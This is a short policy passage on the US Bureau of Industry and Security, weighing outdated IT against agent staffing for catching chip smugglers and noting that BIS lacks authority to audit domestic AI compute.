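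Old IT does more harm at BIS than at the US testing center, UK AISI or Cal OES. It hides connections between companies and wastes reviewers' time. If Congress funded only new systems, BIS would probably make better-informed licensing decisions, but it would catch few additional smugglers until it had more agents. If Congress funded only more agents, they could work through the existing leads and catch more smugglers right away. After finishing those leads, they would depend on the analysts for new cases, and the spreadsheets would start to slow their work.

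BIS would need new legal authority before it could audit compute inside the United States. It has no general duty to register domestic chips and no longer has an order to collect reports on training runs. Without new powers, a modern database would contain little information about the chips in American data centers.
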